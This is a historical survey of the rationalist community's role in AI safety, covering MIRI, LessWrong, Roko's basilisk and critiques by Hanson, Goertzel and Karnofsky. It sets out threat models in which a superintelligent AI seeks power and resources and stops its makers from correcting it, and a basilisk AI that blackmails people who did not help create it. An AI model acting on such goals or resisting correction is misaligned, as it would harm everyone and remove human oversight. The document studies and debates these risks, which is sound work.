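# How the rationalist community became the centre of AI safety advocacy, and how its early warnings were received

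## Who the rationalists are and what they warned about

The rationalist community is a network of people who study how to reason better, centred on the blogs LessWrong and Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten). They take much of their method from probability theory and psychologists' work on systematic errors of judgement. They have no connection with the philosophical rationalism of Descartes. Many live in the San Francisco Bay Area, some of them in shared houses. The public knows them mainly for warning that a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task, could end human life.

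The rationalists gave that warning from the early 2000s, when few AI researchers were interested. AI safety is the field and movement that tries to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Since about 2015, much of its money, staff and organising has gathered around the rationalists and around effective altruism (EA), an overlapping movement whose members try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Observers have put this down to respectable backers, rich donors, personal connections, the absence of any rival group, and the public attention that came with capable AI. To weigh those explanations, readers need to know who the rationalists were, what they argued, and what being at the centre of a field would mean.

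### From a mailing list to a set of institutions

The rationalist community grew out of Extropians, a 1990s mailing list where technology enthusiasts discussed cryonics, nanotechnology and artificial minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky subscribed as a teenager. In *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he launched a breakaway list, acknowledged Extropians as its parent, and passed on a complaint that Extropians members spent too little time on what to do now. The "singularity" of the title is the point at which minds smarter than ours take over technical progress and people can no longer foresee events.

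His next list was SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", for people willing to discuss the most startling technologies. The Timelines wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first email to 6 February 2000. In *My recollection of how this all got started*, an early subscriber remembers a long debate over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's) would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous, and eventually convinced the subscriber.

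In July of the same year Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute initially planned to build the kind of AI it later warned about. Its tax filings, quoted in the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky's 2001 announcement, described the long-term aim as bringing about the Singularity directly. Between 2000 and 2003 he came to believe that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) already treated benevolence as something engineers would have to design, since an artificial mind need not resemble a human one. From 2007 the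 institute's stated mission included safety and creating a research community.

According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky despaired of how his correspondents on SL4 reasoned, withdrew to work on AI safety alone, made less progress than he had hoped, and then decided to teach the skills he thought the research required. He had told SL4 as early as April 2003 that he hoped to write a book on rationality to attract "extremely bright programmers", so for him, at least, the community's interest in rationality began as a way to recruit people for AI safety.

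He carried out the plan on a blog. In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, with Yudkowsky as the other main writer. An early version of the site lists 21 contributors, including Nick Bostrom of Oxford and several other academic economists and philosophers. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his own posts there, later known as the Sequences, to seed LessWrong, a site where anyone could register and post. In its report for that year, the institute (SIAI) called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and noted that many of its visiting fellows had first found the institute through the site. Readers also arrived through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction that Yudkowsky published in instalments from 2010 to 2015. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter had discovered the site through the story.

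The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a spin-off of the Singularity Institute, opened in Berkeley in 2012 and taught the community's techniques in workshops, holding about 60 by early 2020. On 13 February 2013 Scott Alexander, a popular LessWrong contributor, started the blog Slate Star Codex, which drew many of the readers that LessWrong was beginning to lose.

### The warning as an argument

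The rationalists' case for worry runs over thousands of pages, but its skeleton is short:

1. Machines can come to exceed human ability at nearly every mental task.
2. An AI that is good at designing AI may then improve itself quickly, and pass far beyond human ability before people can respond.
3. Ability does not bring good goals. A highly capable system could pursue almost any aim.
4. Most aims are easier to achieve with more resources and more power, so most highly capable systems would tend to acquire them.
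5. The first failure may be final, because a system that has outgrown its makers can stop them from correcting it.

If all five hold, people need to solve alignment before anyone builds a superintelligence. Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI pursue what its makers or users intend.

MIRI summarised its case in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013). It called the second premise the "intelligence explosion": a sufficiently smart AI could do things in a short time that bring large returns it can reinvest, such as improving its own algorithms or buying or stealing server time. The third is the "orthogonality thesis", whose stock example is a powerful and perfectly rational agent that only wants to make paperclips. For the fourth, MIRI observed that filling a galaxy with either happy beings or paperclips requires matter and energy. An AI could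 therefore be dangerous without hating anyone, since "you are made of atoms it can use for something else".

The orthogonality thesis is weaker than it may sound. LessWrong's *Orthogonality thesis* presents it as a claim about which minds are possible, including kind ones, and it does not imply anything about which of them engineers will build. To argue that a bad AI is likely, and not just possible, MIRI needed two further theses. The first is that human values are complex in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity: even the shortest computer program that fully described them would be long, so nobody will hit on them by accident. The second is that they are fragile. Dialling nine of the ten digits of a phone number does not reach someone 90 per cent like the person you wanted, and an AI with nearly all of our values might leave out one that matters. MIRI's example is a species that shares our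 values but has a much lower capacity for boredom, and spends its computing power replaying a single best experience. The strength of the argument therefore depends largely on whether the process by which people give goals to real AI systems picks values at random, reproduces human values with some missing, or works better than either.

The fifth premise, that failure is final, comes from combining the second and fourth, and no thesis on MIRI's list matches it. Engineers can normally learn from failures because a collapsed bridge doesn't prevent anyone from building a better one. An AI system that had become more capable than its makers, and had reason to protect its goal, would prevent them from trying again. If AI improved slowly and in many places at once, early failures would be smaller and people could learn from them, so the claim that failure is final depends heavily on the claim about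 speed.

Members of the community disagreed about the speed from early on. In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it at length on Overcoming Bias, the community's first blog, which Hanson had co-founded. Yudkowsky thought that one project could leap ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson doubted this. He expected advances to spread among many competing groups, and he gave more weight to the prospect of copying human brains into computers. MIRI later published the exchange as a book. Hanson remained a respected participant in the community even though he rejected a central part of its most famous argument.

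MIRI also drew different conclusions from the argument in 2013 than it does now. It wanted basic research to start early and a careful project to have enough of an advantage to build a stable, friendly AI before a careless one built something worse. It did not see stopping bad actors as the main task. A decade later it was calling for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

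### Those who said it first

The first premises of the rationalists' warnings predate the community by half a century. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), came closer to the problem of giving machines the wrong goals. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a machine that plays a war game by rules of victory that don't match what the country wants. It might win on points but sacrifice national survival. He compared the danger to the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the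 boy nearly drowns. Wiener also expected learning machines to develop strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers", which would leave people little time to notice the mistake. He credited the fear of machine dominance to the nineteenth-century novelist Samuel Butler.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked under Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the mechanism for the second premise. Good (1962) predicted that machines could make useful political and economic suggestions if "properly 'motivated'", and that such suggestions would be needed because of the unemployment and overpopulation the machines would cause. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at all intellectual activities could design even better machines. He called the result an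 "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that many who quote him leave out. Yet Good opened the same paper by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, brought these ideas to the mailing-list generation in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which quotes Good at length and traces the word "singularity" back to John von Neumann.

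The rationalists acknowledged these debts. Muehlhauser (2012), then the Singularity Institute's director, compiled a timeline of early statements, including Turing's and Good's, in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. A LessWrong post noted how closely Wiener's paper anticipated the forum's own discussions. Turing, Wiener and Good had all raised the problem and then gone on to other work. The rationalists added a more detailed account of why good goals would be hard to specify, and an organisation that paid people to work on the problem year after year.

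### Four groups that people confuse

News reports often use "rationalist", "effective altruist", "AI safety researcher" and "doomer" for the same people. One person can belong to several of these groups, but people belong to them for different reasons.

Rationalists are part of a social and intellectual network whose members read the same blogs, go to meetups and share habits of argument. Many of them do no work on AI. Effective altruism (EA) is defined more by commitment to a project, which may lead its members to work on malaria nets or farm animals as readily as on AI. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 664 of 3,060 respondents, or 22 per cent, called themselves effective altruists. As EA grew, the share of surveyed effective altruists who had first heard of the movement through LessWrong fell from 31 per cent in 2014 to 8 per cent in 2020. *My recollection of how this all got started*,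 by an early SL4 subscriber, describes the merger from the inside, saying that "EA started to eat AI safety" and that the writer accepted the EA label too after about a year.

AI safety research is an occupation whose boundaries are disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the term should cover all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. They also find that people in the field often speak and act as if the term meant catastrophic risks from future systems. This history uses the narrower meaning because the rationalists' warning produced it.

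AI safety campaigners try to change laws, company policy or public opinion. Some are rationalists, but their methods can put them at odds with researchers, many of whom work for the companies the campaigners want to stop. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses both the protest group PauseAI and a more technical set of "AI safety insiders", and criticises the insiders for sounding the alarm before building a broad coalition.

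Four well-known people are hard to classify in these terms, and the hardest is Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the worry to a wide readership. He was an academic with his own institute at Oxford, but he also appears on that early list of contributors to Overcoming Bias. Wei Dai, in *everything-list and the Singularity*, described LessWrong in its early days as sponsored by Bostrom's institute and "effectively 'owned'" by Yudkowsky. Bostrom developed his ideas in close exchange with the community, so his case is not clear evidence either that a university discovered the problem independently or that the community was endorsing itself.

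Stuart Russell is easier to classify, as an AI safety researcher whom the rationalists' ideas reached. He is a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and he had a full career in AI before he took up safety. The 2009 edition of the textbook was the first to mention Friendly AI, and it cited Yudkowsky. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes both Russell and Bostrom as high-profile endorsers of a young field. Unlike Bostrom, Russell had not helped to build the rationalist community's institutions.

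Paul Christiano belongs to both groups. He wrote on LessWrong and co-wrote a 2014 paper with Yudkowsky and others on cooperation between computer programs that can read each other's code. He then helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's preferences between its outputs. AI companies widely adopted the method for their chatbots. Geoffrey Hinton came from mainstream AI research, where he helped create modern neural networks. After leaving Google in 2023, he began to speak publicly about the danger that machines might take control. He did not help found any of the rationalists' institutions, and of the four groups he is closest to the campaigners.

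### What would make a community a hub

A hub is a group through which an unusually large share of a field's people, money and ideas pass. It need not contain most of the field's members or control what they do, and a group can originate a subject without remaining its hub. Social scientists use a related term, "epistemic community". In the standard definition, which *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) draws on, this is a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) use the term more loosely for a community with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They conclude that several overlapping groups interested in EA, existential risk (a danger that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects) and the long-term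 future have merged into one such community. The rationalists of 2005 met the looser definition but not the stricter one, because hardly anyone recognised them as experts.

Four kinds of evidence can help settle, at least roughly, whether the rationalists are a hub. One is the share of all AI safety grants that goes to the community's organisations or comes from donors close to it. According to the EA Forum's page on LessWrong, three grant-makers had supported the site and its parent organisation by June 2022: the Survival and Flourishing Fund with over $2.3 million, the Future Fund with $2 million and Open Philanthropy with $760,000. These figures show that the community's main meeting place relied on a few funders, but not how much of the whole field's money passed through it.

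Influence on staffing can be measured by how many people at AI safety organisations entered the field through the blogs, the workshops or EA groups. Meeting places, including forums, offices and conferences, mattered more than usual because as late as 2021 AI safety had no independent conference, only workshops and panels at larger AI events. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the field as an intellectual ecosystem that its members built for themselves outside the universities. Shared vocabulary is the easiest sign to observe but the least conclusive, since a civil servant may write "alignment" in a report without ever having read LessWrong. It is best treated as a trace of influence and weighed alongside the money and the careers.

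*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps who writes papers with whom in AI safety and in AI ethics, the neighbouring field that deals mainly with present harms such as discrimination. Over 80 per cent of collaborations stay within a single field, and the links between the two depend on a handful of authors, without whom the fields would be much further apart. This is strong evidence that AI safety is a tightly connected cluster, although the map does not show which authors are rationalists. The study by Ahmed and colleagues does not isolate rationalists either, because it covers the merged community, in which effective altruists are at least as prominent as readers of LessWrong.

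### Why the story divides at 2015

Before 2015, a person who wanted to work full time on catastrophic risk from AI had few possible employers besides MIRI and Bostrom's institute, but that changed over the next two years. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) places the start of AI safety as a formal field in the mid-2010s, when organisations were beginning to adopt AI systems, and traces its first ideas to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Funding also changed. Peter Thiel, a technology investor, had been an important supporter of MIRI since 2006 but stopped being one in 2015. Open Philanthropy made its first grants to CFAR and MIRI in 2016, including $500,000 for MIRI despite "strong reservations" about the research it had reviewed. The year 2015 is an approximate marker for a change that took from about 2014 to 2017, while LessWrong was at its quietest.

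| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky starts the SL4 mailing list; he and Brian and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute |
| 2001 | Yudkowsky publishes *Creating Friendly AI* |
| 2005 | The Singularity Institute moves from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 2006 | The institute holds its first Singularity Summit, at Stanford; Hanson starts Overcoming Bias |
| 2008 | Hanson and Yudkowsky debate how fast AI could improve itself |
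| 2009 | Yudkowsky starts LessWrong |
| 2011 | Effective altruism gets its name |
| 2012 | CFAR opens in Berkeley |
| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI; Alexander starts Slate Star Codex |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others found OpenAI |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes its first grants to CFAR and MIRI |
| 2017 | A new team relaunches LessWrong |
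| 2021 | Alexander's blog returns as Astral Codex Ten; the LessWrong team becomes Lightcone Infrastructure |
| 2022 | The cryptocurrency exchange FTX goes bankrupt, ending its Future Fund; OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2023 | Hinton leaves Google and warns of the danger; MIRI turns to policy and public communication |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
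| 2026 | Academic studies of AI safety still trace its founding ideas to Bostrom and Yudkowsky |

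## How the warnings were received before 2015

Some people laughed at the rationalists' warnings before 2015, but the response was more varied than the common story of universal ridicule suggests. Most AI researchers ignored the warnings, or heard them briefly and doubted them. Some journalists and novelists made fun of them. A few well-informed critics worked through the argument and disagreed, and a small number of people, some of them rich, accepted it and began to fund the cause. In June 2010 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell (2010), wrote on its blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. In the same post he told donors that he did not consider the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, a strong opportunity to do good.

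### What AI researchers thought

The early warnings were largely neglected, so few documents record a response to them. The nearest thing to an official verdict came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Margaret Boden, but nobody from the Singularity Institute. After several months of emails and calls, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The chairs chose the site partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering.

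That August the chairs published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman 2009). It described "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and similar doubt about any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup that studied these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. The chairs did not give those reasons, although they remarked that AI researchers found the pace of their field somewhat disappointing. They attributed the worry to lay people, science fiction and futurists, and the only futurist they named was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expected the singularity to go well. They did not discuss whether a capable machine would have good goals or seek power. The report is good evidence that leading researchers doubted rapid self-improvement, but it does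 not answer the rest of the rationalists' argument.

The panel did take parts of the subject seriously. Its members broadly agreed that more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be worthwhile, and some wanted technical work to define an "intelligence explosion" and estimate its likelihood. At least one member, David McAllester, expected such an event. *The Singularity* (2009), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, describes McAllester's prediction of an "AI Chain Reaction" in which a computer repeatedly improves itself. He thought this could happen within a couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. Fortnow disagreed, arguing that people think in ways computers never can. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the Stanford project of that name back to the panel.

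Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member known on the forum as XiXiDu, began emailing researchers individually in 2011 and eventually interviewed 37 experts, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*. He asked when they expected AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Twenty gave full numerical answers. Their median estimates were a 10 per cent chance by 2025, a 50 per cent chance by 2035 and a 90 per cent chance by 2070.

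Kruel also asked how likely human extinction was if someone built AI badly, meaning that the AI could modify itself and nobody had proved it safe. Most respondents seem to have found extinction implausible. Brandon Rohrer put it below 1 per cent and Peter Gacs near 1 per cent, while Pat Hayes answered "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Michael Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance, and thought they would survive only if "our robot masters decide to keep some of us around".

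Respondents who gave dates typically thought there was an even chance of human-level AI within about 25 years, so they largely accepted the rationalists' first premise. They rejected the claim that a capable machine would lead to catastrophe. But the sample was small and not random. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* reproduces an email in which Kruel told the researchers that he was conducting an informal interview for a community blog, and he could count only those who replied. Of the 27 whose forecasts were detailed enough for a later dataset, 10 specialised in AGI, a small field that attracts people who think AGI is achievable. The wording of the questions may also have affected the answers. One LessWrong commenter warned Kruel that his questions sounded loaded and could make researchers less receptive to serious arguments about the risk.

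Some researchers doubted the warnings because they saw every day how badly their own programs worked. In January 2013 the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price argued in the New York Times that the singularity was worth considering because of its potential danger. Dechter (2013) replied in *Is AI scary?* that he was "not remotely worried", and introduced himself as someone who had been toiling for months on an AI algorithm.

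The institute was partly responsible for the neglect. In May 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, its new director, listed what had been wrong with it before September 2011. It had produced very few peer-reviewed papers and had no list of the research problems it was working on. Anyone who wanted the basics of AI risk in plain language had to read either a book chapter by Yudkowsky or his Sequences, which ran to more than a million words. An AI researcher who followed only the field's journals and conferences would have seen little of the institute's work.

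### Jokes, religion and the basilisk

The comparison with religion reached a large newspaper audience in 2009 through a scientist, Horvitz. *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, a New York Times report on the AAAI panel, quoted him as saying that "Technologists are replacing religion" and that their ideas resembled the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that God will carry the faithful up to heaven. The article then turned to Kurzweil's "technological utopia" and did not mention Yudkowsky. The rationalists feared what Kurzweil looked forward to, but outsiders had good reason to confuse the two, because Yudkowsky's organisation had "Singularity" in its name and Kurzweil was one of its advisers and spoke at its conferences.

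Coverage of those conferences was more amused than hostile. The American libertarian magazine *Reason* (2007) reported that about 600 "technosavants" had gathered in San Francisco to ask, among other things, whether a superintelligence would turn the Earth, "including the messy organic bits like us", into computing material. It also accurately explained that the institute wanted to ensure any such machine was friendly to humans. Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi* (2010) was sharper. According to the Timelines wiki, it features a "Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project" modelled on the institute's plans, a website called Overpowering Falsehood, and a character partly inspired by both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Members of the community knew how they looked to outsiders. A LessWrong thread titled "Cult impressions of Less Wrong/Singularity Institute" was still attracting comments in January 2013.

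The episode that did most to make the forum look strange was its own work. On 23 July 2010 a user named Roko Mijic posted a thought experiment that became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills with its gaze. It drew on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's account of how an agent should choose when other agents can predict its choices. Roko's reasoning ran roughly as follows:

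1. An otherwise benevolent superintelligence may exist one day, and the sooner it exists, the more good it can do.
2. It cannot influence the past directly. But people in the past can reason about what it will do, and those who expect it to punish them for not helping have a reason to help.
3. It might therefore adopt a policy of punishing everyone who knew it might exist and did not work to create it.
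4. Anyone who has read this far now knows, and so becomes a possible target.

Yudkowsky rejected the argument. He pointed out that once the AI exists, punishing people gains it nothing, because they have already made their choices. The blackmail would also require people to know far more about a future mind than they can. He also called Roko an idiot, took down the post and banned discussion of the topic on LessWrong for five years. He explained that Roko had reported someone having nightmares about the idea, and that he worried another version of the argument might work.

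The ban drew more attention to the idea than it had ever had. It suggested to outsiders that the forum's leader believed in the basilisk, and it stopped members from explaining on their own site why the argument failed. In July 2014 David Auerbach wrote about the affair in Slate, which called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". He thought Yudkowsky and much of the forum saw the singularity as the arrival of a machine God. But Gwern, a writer who used the forum, observed that only a few members took the basilisk very seriously, and later accounts dismissed the reports of panic as exaggerated.

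The rationalists' warning concerns a superintelligence whose goals its makers got wrong. It does not depend on timeless decision theory or on punishment for people who failed to help, so the basilisk fails as a criticism of it. Roko's AI is meant to be benevolent in other respects, and according to a 2015 account by Rob Bensinger, Roko offered the scenario as a reason not to build such a machine. The affair is better evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement as a moderator, and about how odd a community's private concerns can look to people who first read about them in a magazine.

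### Critics who worked through the argument

Robin Hanson, an economist, made the first long public challenge in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. Both men thought the subject deserved serious thought, but Hanson expected that no small group would keep the gains from AI to itself. He argued from economic history that farming and industry had each made economies grow much faster, and that the gains had spread both times because people copied, traded with and hired from one another. Yudkowsky replied that history was a poor guide because no earlier inventor had been able to redesign the mind that did the inventing.

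Ben Goertzel had even closer ties to the institute. He ran a company that was trying to build AGI, had held the title of Director of Research at the institute, and had received funding from both organisations for his open-source project, OpenCog, in 2008. In October 2010 he explained why he disagreed with his former colleagues in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). He defined the "Scary Idea" as the belief that building advanced AGI without a design proved safe in advance would very probably end the human race. He was responding to commenters on his blog who took that belief literally. Several had told him they hoped his project would fail so that it didn't kill everybody, and one compared going ahead without certainty to committing the Holocaust.

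Goertzel complained that he could find no clear logical argument for the idea, although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. He therefore reconstructed one from four premises and assessed each:

- **A mind picked at random would probably not be friendly to humans.** Goertzel found this reasonably plausible. He thought great intelligence might bring some feeling of connection with other minds, but was not confident of that either.
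- **Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would drift away from them.** He doubted it. Human values had changed through history and already took many forms, which suggested to him that they were robust.
- **An AI that reaches a certain level will probably improve itself very fast, and people will not be able to stop it.** He accepted that this could happen, but only after a machine had plainly shown the general intelligence of a very clever human. He expected the road to that point to be fairly gradual.
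- **Such a takeoff will almost certainly go badly unless someone has proved the AI safe first.** He had no strong view of the odds, and expected to learn more from experiments with early systems.

He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. He argued that a proof would depend on assumptions about physics that scientists may later revise, that nobody could define "safety" precisely enough to prove it, and that any efficient general intelligence would probably be somewhat unpredictable. He proposed instead building simple systems such as "artificial toddlers" and robot helpers, studying their ethics as well as their abilities, and then deciding what to do next, which might include pausing. But he thought waiting would also do harm, since advanced AI could cure diseases that were killing people every day.

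Despite the title of his essay, Goertzel agreed that AGI might, in the worst case, wipe out humanity. He objected that the institute had shown such a disaster to be possible and then treated it as likely. He was right that in 2010 the institute had no short public statement of its case. MIRI's numbered theses appeared only in 2013. In the meantime, the institute talked with him. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) began with a list of points they agreed on, including that humanity was "on a risky course in general".

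### Karnofsky's critique and the institute's reply

The most thorough criticism of the period came from Karnofsky, who was deciding whether to recommend the institute to donors. By May 2012 he had read most of the Sequences and talked at length with the institute's supporters, including Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. He then published his conclusions on LessWrong itself. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* raised three objections to the institute's reasoning and several complaints about how it worked. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky replied at length that summer.

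**A "Friendly" AI would still be extremely dangerous.** The institute hoped to give an AI a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes, and to design it so that the highest-scoring outcomes would be good for people. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if the institute succeeded and 100 of the world's most capable experts checked the proof that the AI was safe. The proof might contain an error, the formula might leave out something important, or the AI might misunderstand the world. He cited Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, who had pointed out that cryptographers were still finding mistakes in their security proofs after decades of practice. Karnofsky argued that switching on such a machine without experiments would mean placing "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory".

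Muehlhauser accepted most of this. He replied that the institute had always thought the problem very hard and had claimed only that research could reduce the risk. The objection was persuasive only if there was a safer alternative, so it depended on the next objection.

Karnofsky argued that the institute ignored the difference between tools and agents. Both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data available. A tool then reports that action and its likely results, while an agent carries it out. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, then leaves the user to decide whether to take it. Karnofsky thought most software worked like a tool, that a very capable AI could too, and that people could use such an AI to study safety before anyone built an agent. He thought the institute was promoting the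 more dangerous design by concentrating on friendly agents, and he concluded that any effect its work had on the risk of extinction would be to increase it.

Yudkowsky wrote a separate reply to this objection. He argued that a tool of that power would need much the same safety work as an agent. Someone would have to turn an instruction such as "show the user a good plan" into mathematics, which is harder than it sounds in English, and the program would then pursue whatever the mathematics rewarded. A LessWrong commenter had given the example of someone who asks a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool, built to give reports that are accurate and get results, answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky also argued that users could not always check a tool's advice. If it proposed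 a DNA sequence that would make a cancer-curing protein, no human could confirm by inspection how the protein would fold.

Second, he said that much software acts without asking anyone first. Cars adjust their own stability controls, and trading programs place orders far faster than any person could approve them. Third, he denied that the institute had been negligent in not discussing tools, since John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, I. J. Good and others who had thought about the future of AI had not proposed them as the obvious solution. Muehlhauser added that agents are more useful than tools, so even if the first six teams to reach AGI built only tools, the seventh might build an agent.

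Karnofsky thought the scenario required too many things to happen together. In his view, theories of friendliness would matter only if AGI arrived in a sudden jump, before ordinary AI tools had changed the world and people's understanding of the problem. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that its distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless. He had read the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, but found that it had little bearing on his objections.

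Muehlhauser answered that the institute wanted to train specialists, who would work out which research was likely to stay useful as AI changed. He also denied that the case depended on rapid self-improvement. He argued that machines would come to do most tasks because they are easy to copy and modify, and that they would not automatically do what people wanted. Even without rapid self-improvement, he said, the change could be abrupt. If computers were already powerful enough when someone found the right software, people could turn one AI into billions as quickly as they could copy it.

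Karnofsky also questioned whether the institute was competent to do the work it had chosen. Here its leaders conceded much more.

| Karnofsky's complaint | The institute's answer | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Its arguments were vague | Muehlhauser agreed that many were, or that nobody had written them down | It published plainer introductions, and a numbered summary of its case in 2013 |
| It lacked impressive endorsements | Largely true; it had not tried very hard to get them | Muehlhauser said it had begun to try |
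| It avoided tests of its own ability | It should test itself where it could, but building commercial products would distract it | It began a series of research workshops in November 2012 |
| Its members thought themselves unusually rational, without good evidence | They were probably more rational than most people, but had often overestimated it | It spun off rationality training as CFAR, a plan already under way |
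| It spent its time on things other than AI research | It had to find money and recruits first | In April 2013 it announced less public outreach and more mathematics |
| It lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, out of a budget of $541,080 | It had won court judgments to recover much of the money | Three or four people now checked its accounts regularly |

Some of these changes came before Karnofsky's critique. Muehlhauser had become director in November 2011, six months earlier, and had already introduced a strategic plan, a donor database and monthly progress reports. When a commenter argued that such improvements had depended on extra funding, Muehlhauser disagreed, saying that many of them had cost very little. The list of research problems, for example, had taken him 16 hours to write. His reply lent some support to Karnofsky's suspicion that a lack of money had not held the institute back.

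Larger changes followed the critique. In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation co-founded by Kurzweil, announced that it had bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. The next month the institute renamed itself MIRI, dropping the word "Singularity", which had linked it to Kurzweil in the public mind. Karnofsky continued to talk with MIRI. In an October 2013 conversation, whose transcript Open Philanthropy (2013) published, he asked who at MIRI was doing what, and Yudkowsky said his next task was to describe the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible. Karnofsky later changed his mind about enough of his critique to become one of the field's most important funders.

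### The people who were persuaded

While these arguments went on, a few people with money or technical standing began to take the warning seriously. Jaan Tallinn is the clearest case. He and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched gifts to the institute up to $125,000 in the winter of 2010–11. In May 2011 he began a long correspondence with Karnofsky about the institute. Dario Amodei, who went on to co-found the AI company Anthropic, was on their first call and later reviewed a draft of Karnofsky's critique.

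In a version of the exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn said he wanted research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it began to behave unexpectedly. He also quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, as urging AI developers at a conference in Oxford to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Tallinn did not simply repeat the institute's views. He let pass the suggestion that Friendly AI research would be useless for building a tool, and Yudkowsky, who would have denied it, noted this with some regret.

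In August 2011 Tallinn took the message outside the community, telling a physics conference in Copenhagen that machines more intelligent than people might wipe them out. A physicist who was there described the talk in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a post on the blog Backreaction. The physicist teased Tallinn as "not a man of petty worries", but also wished for something intelligent to tell him and admitted to not knowing much about the topic. Many educated people probably reacted similarly.

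Peter Thiel's support is harder to interpret. He matched $100,000 of donations in the winter of 2005–06 and joined the institute's board of advisers in February 2006. When supporters cited Thiel and Kurzweil as impressive backers, Karnofsky replied that he had found no public statement from either man agreeing with the institute's specific views. He suspected from their talks that they disagreed. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that AGI will be catastrophic by default. Karnofsky thought the two might support the institute because of its conference, or to encourage interest in ambitious technology.

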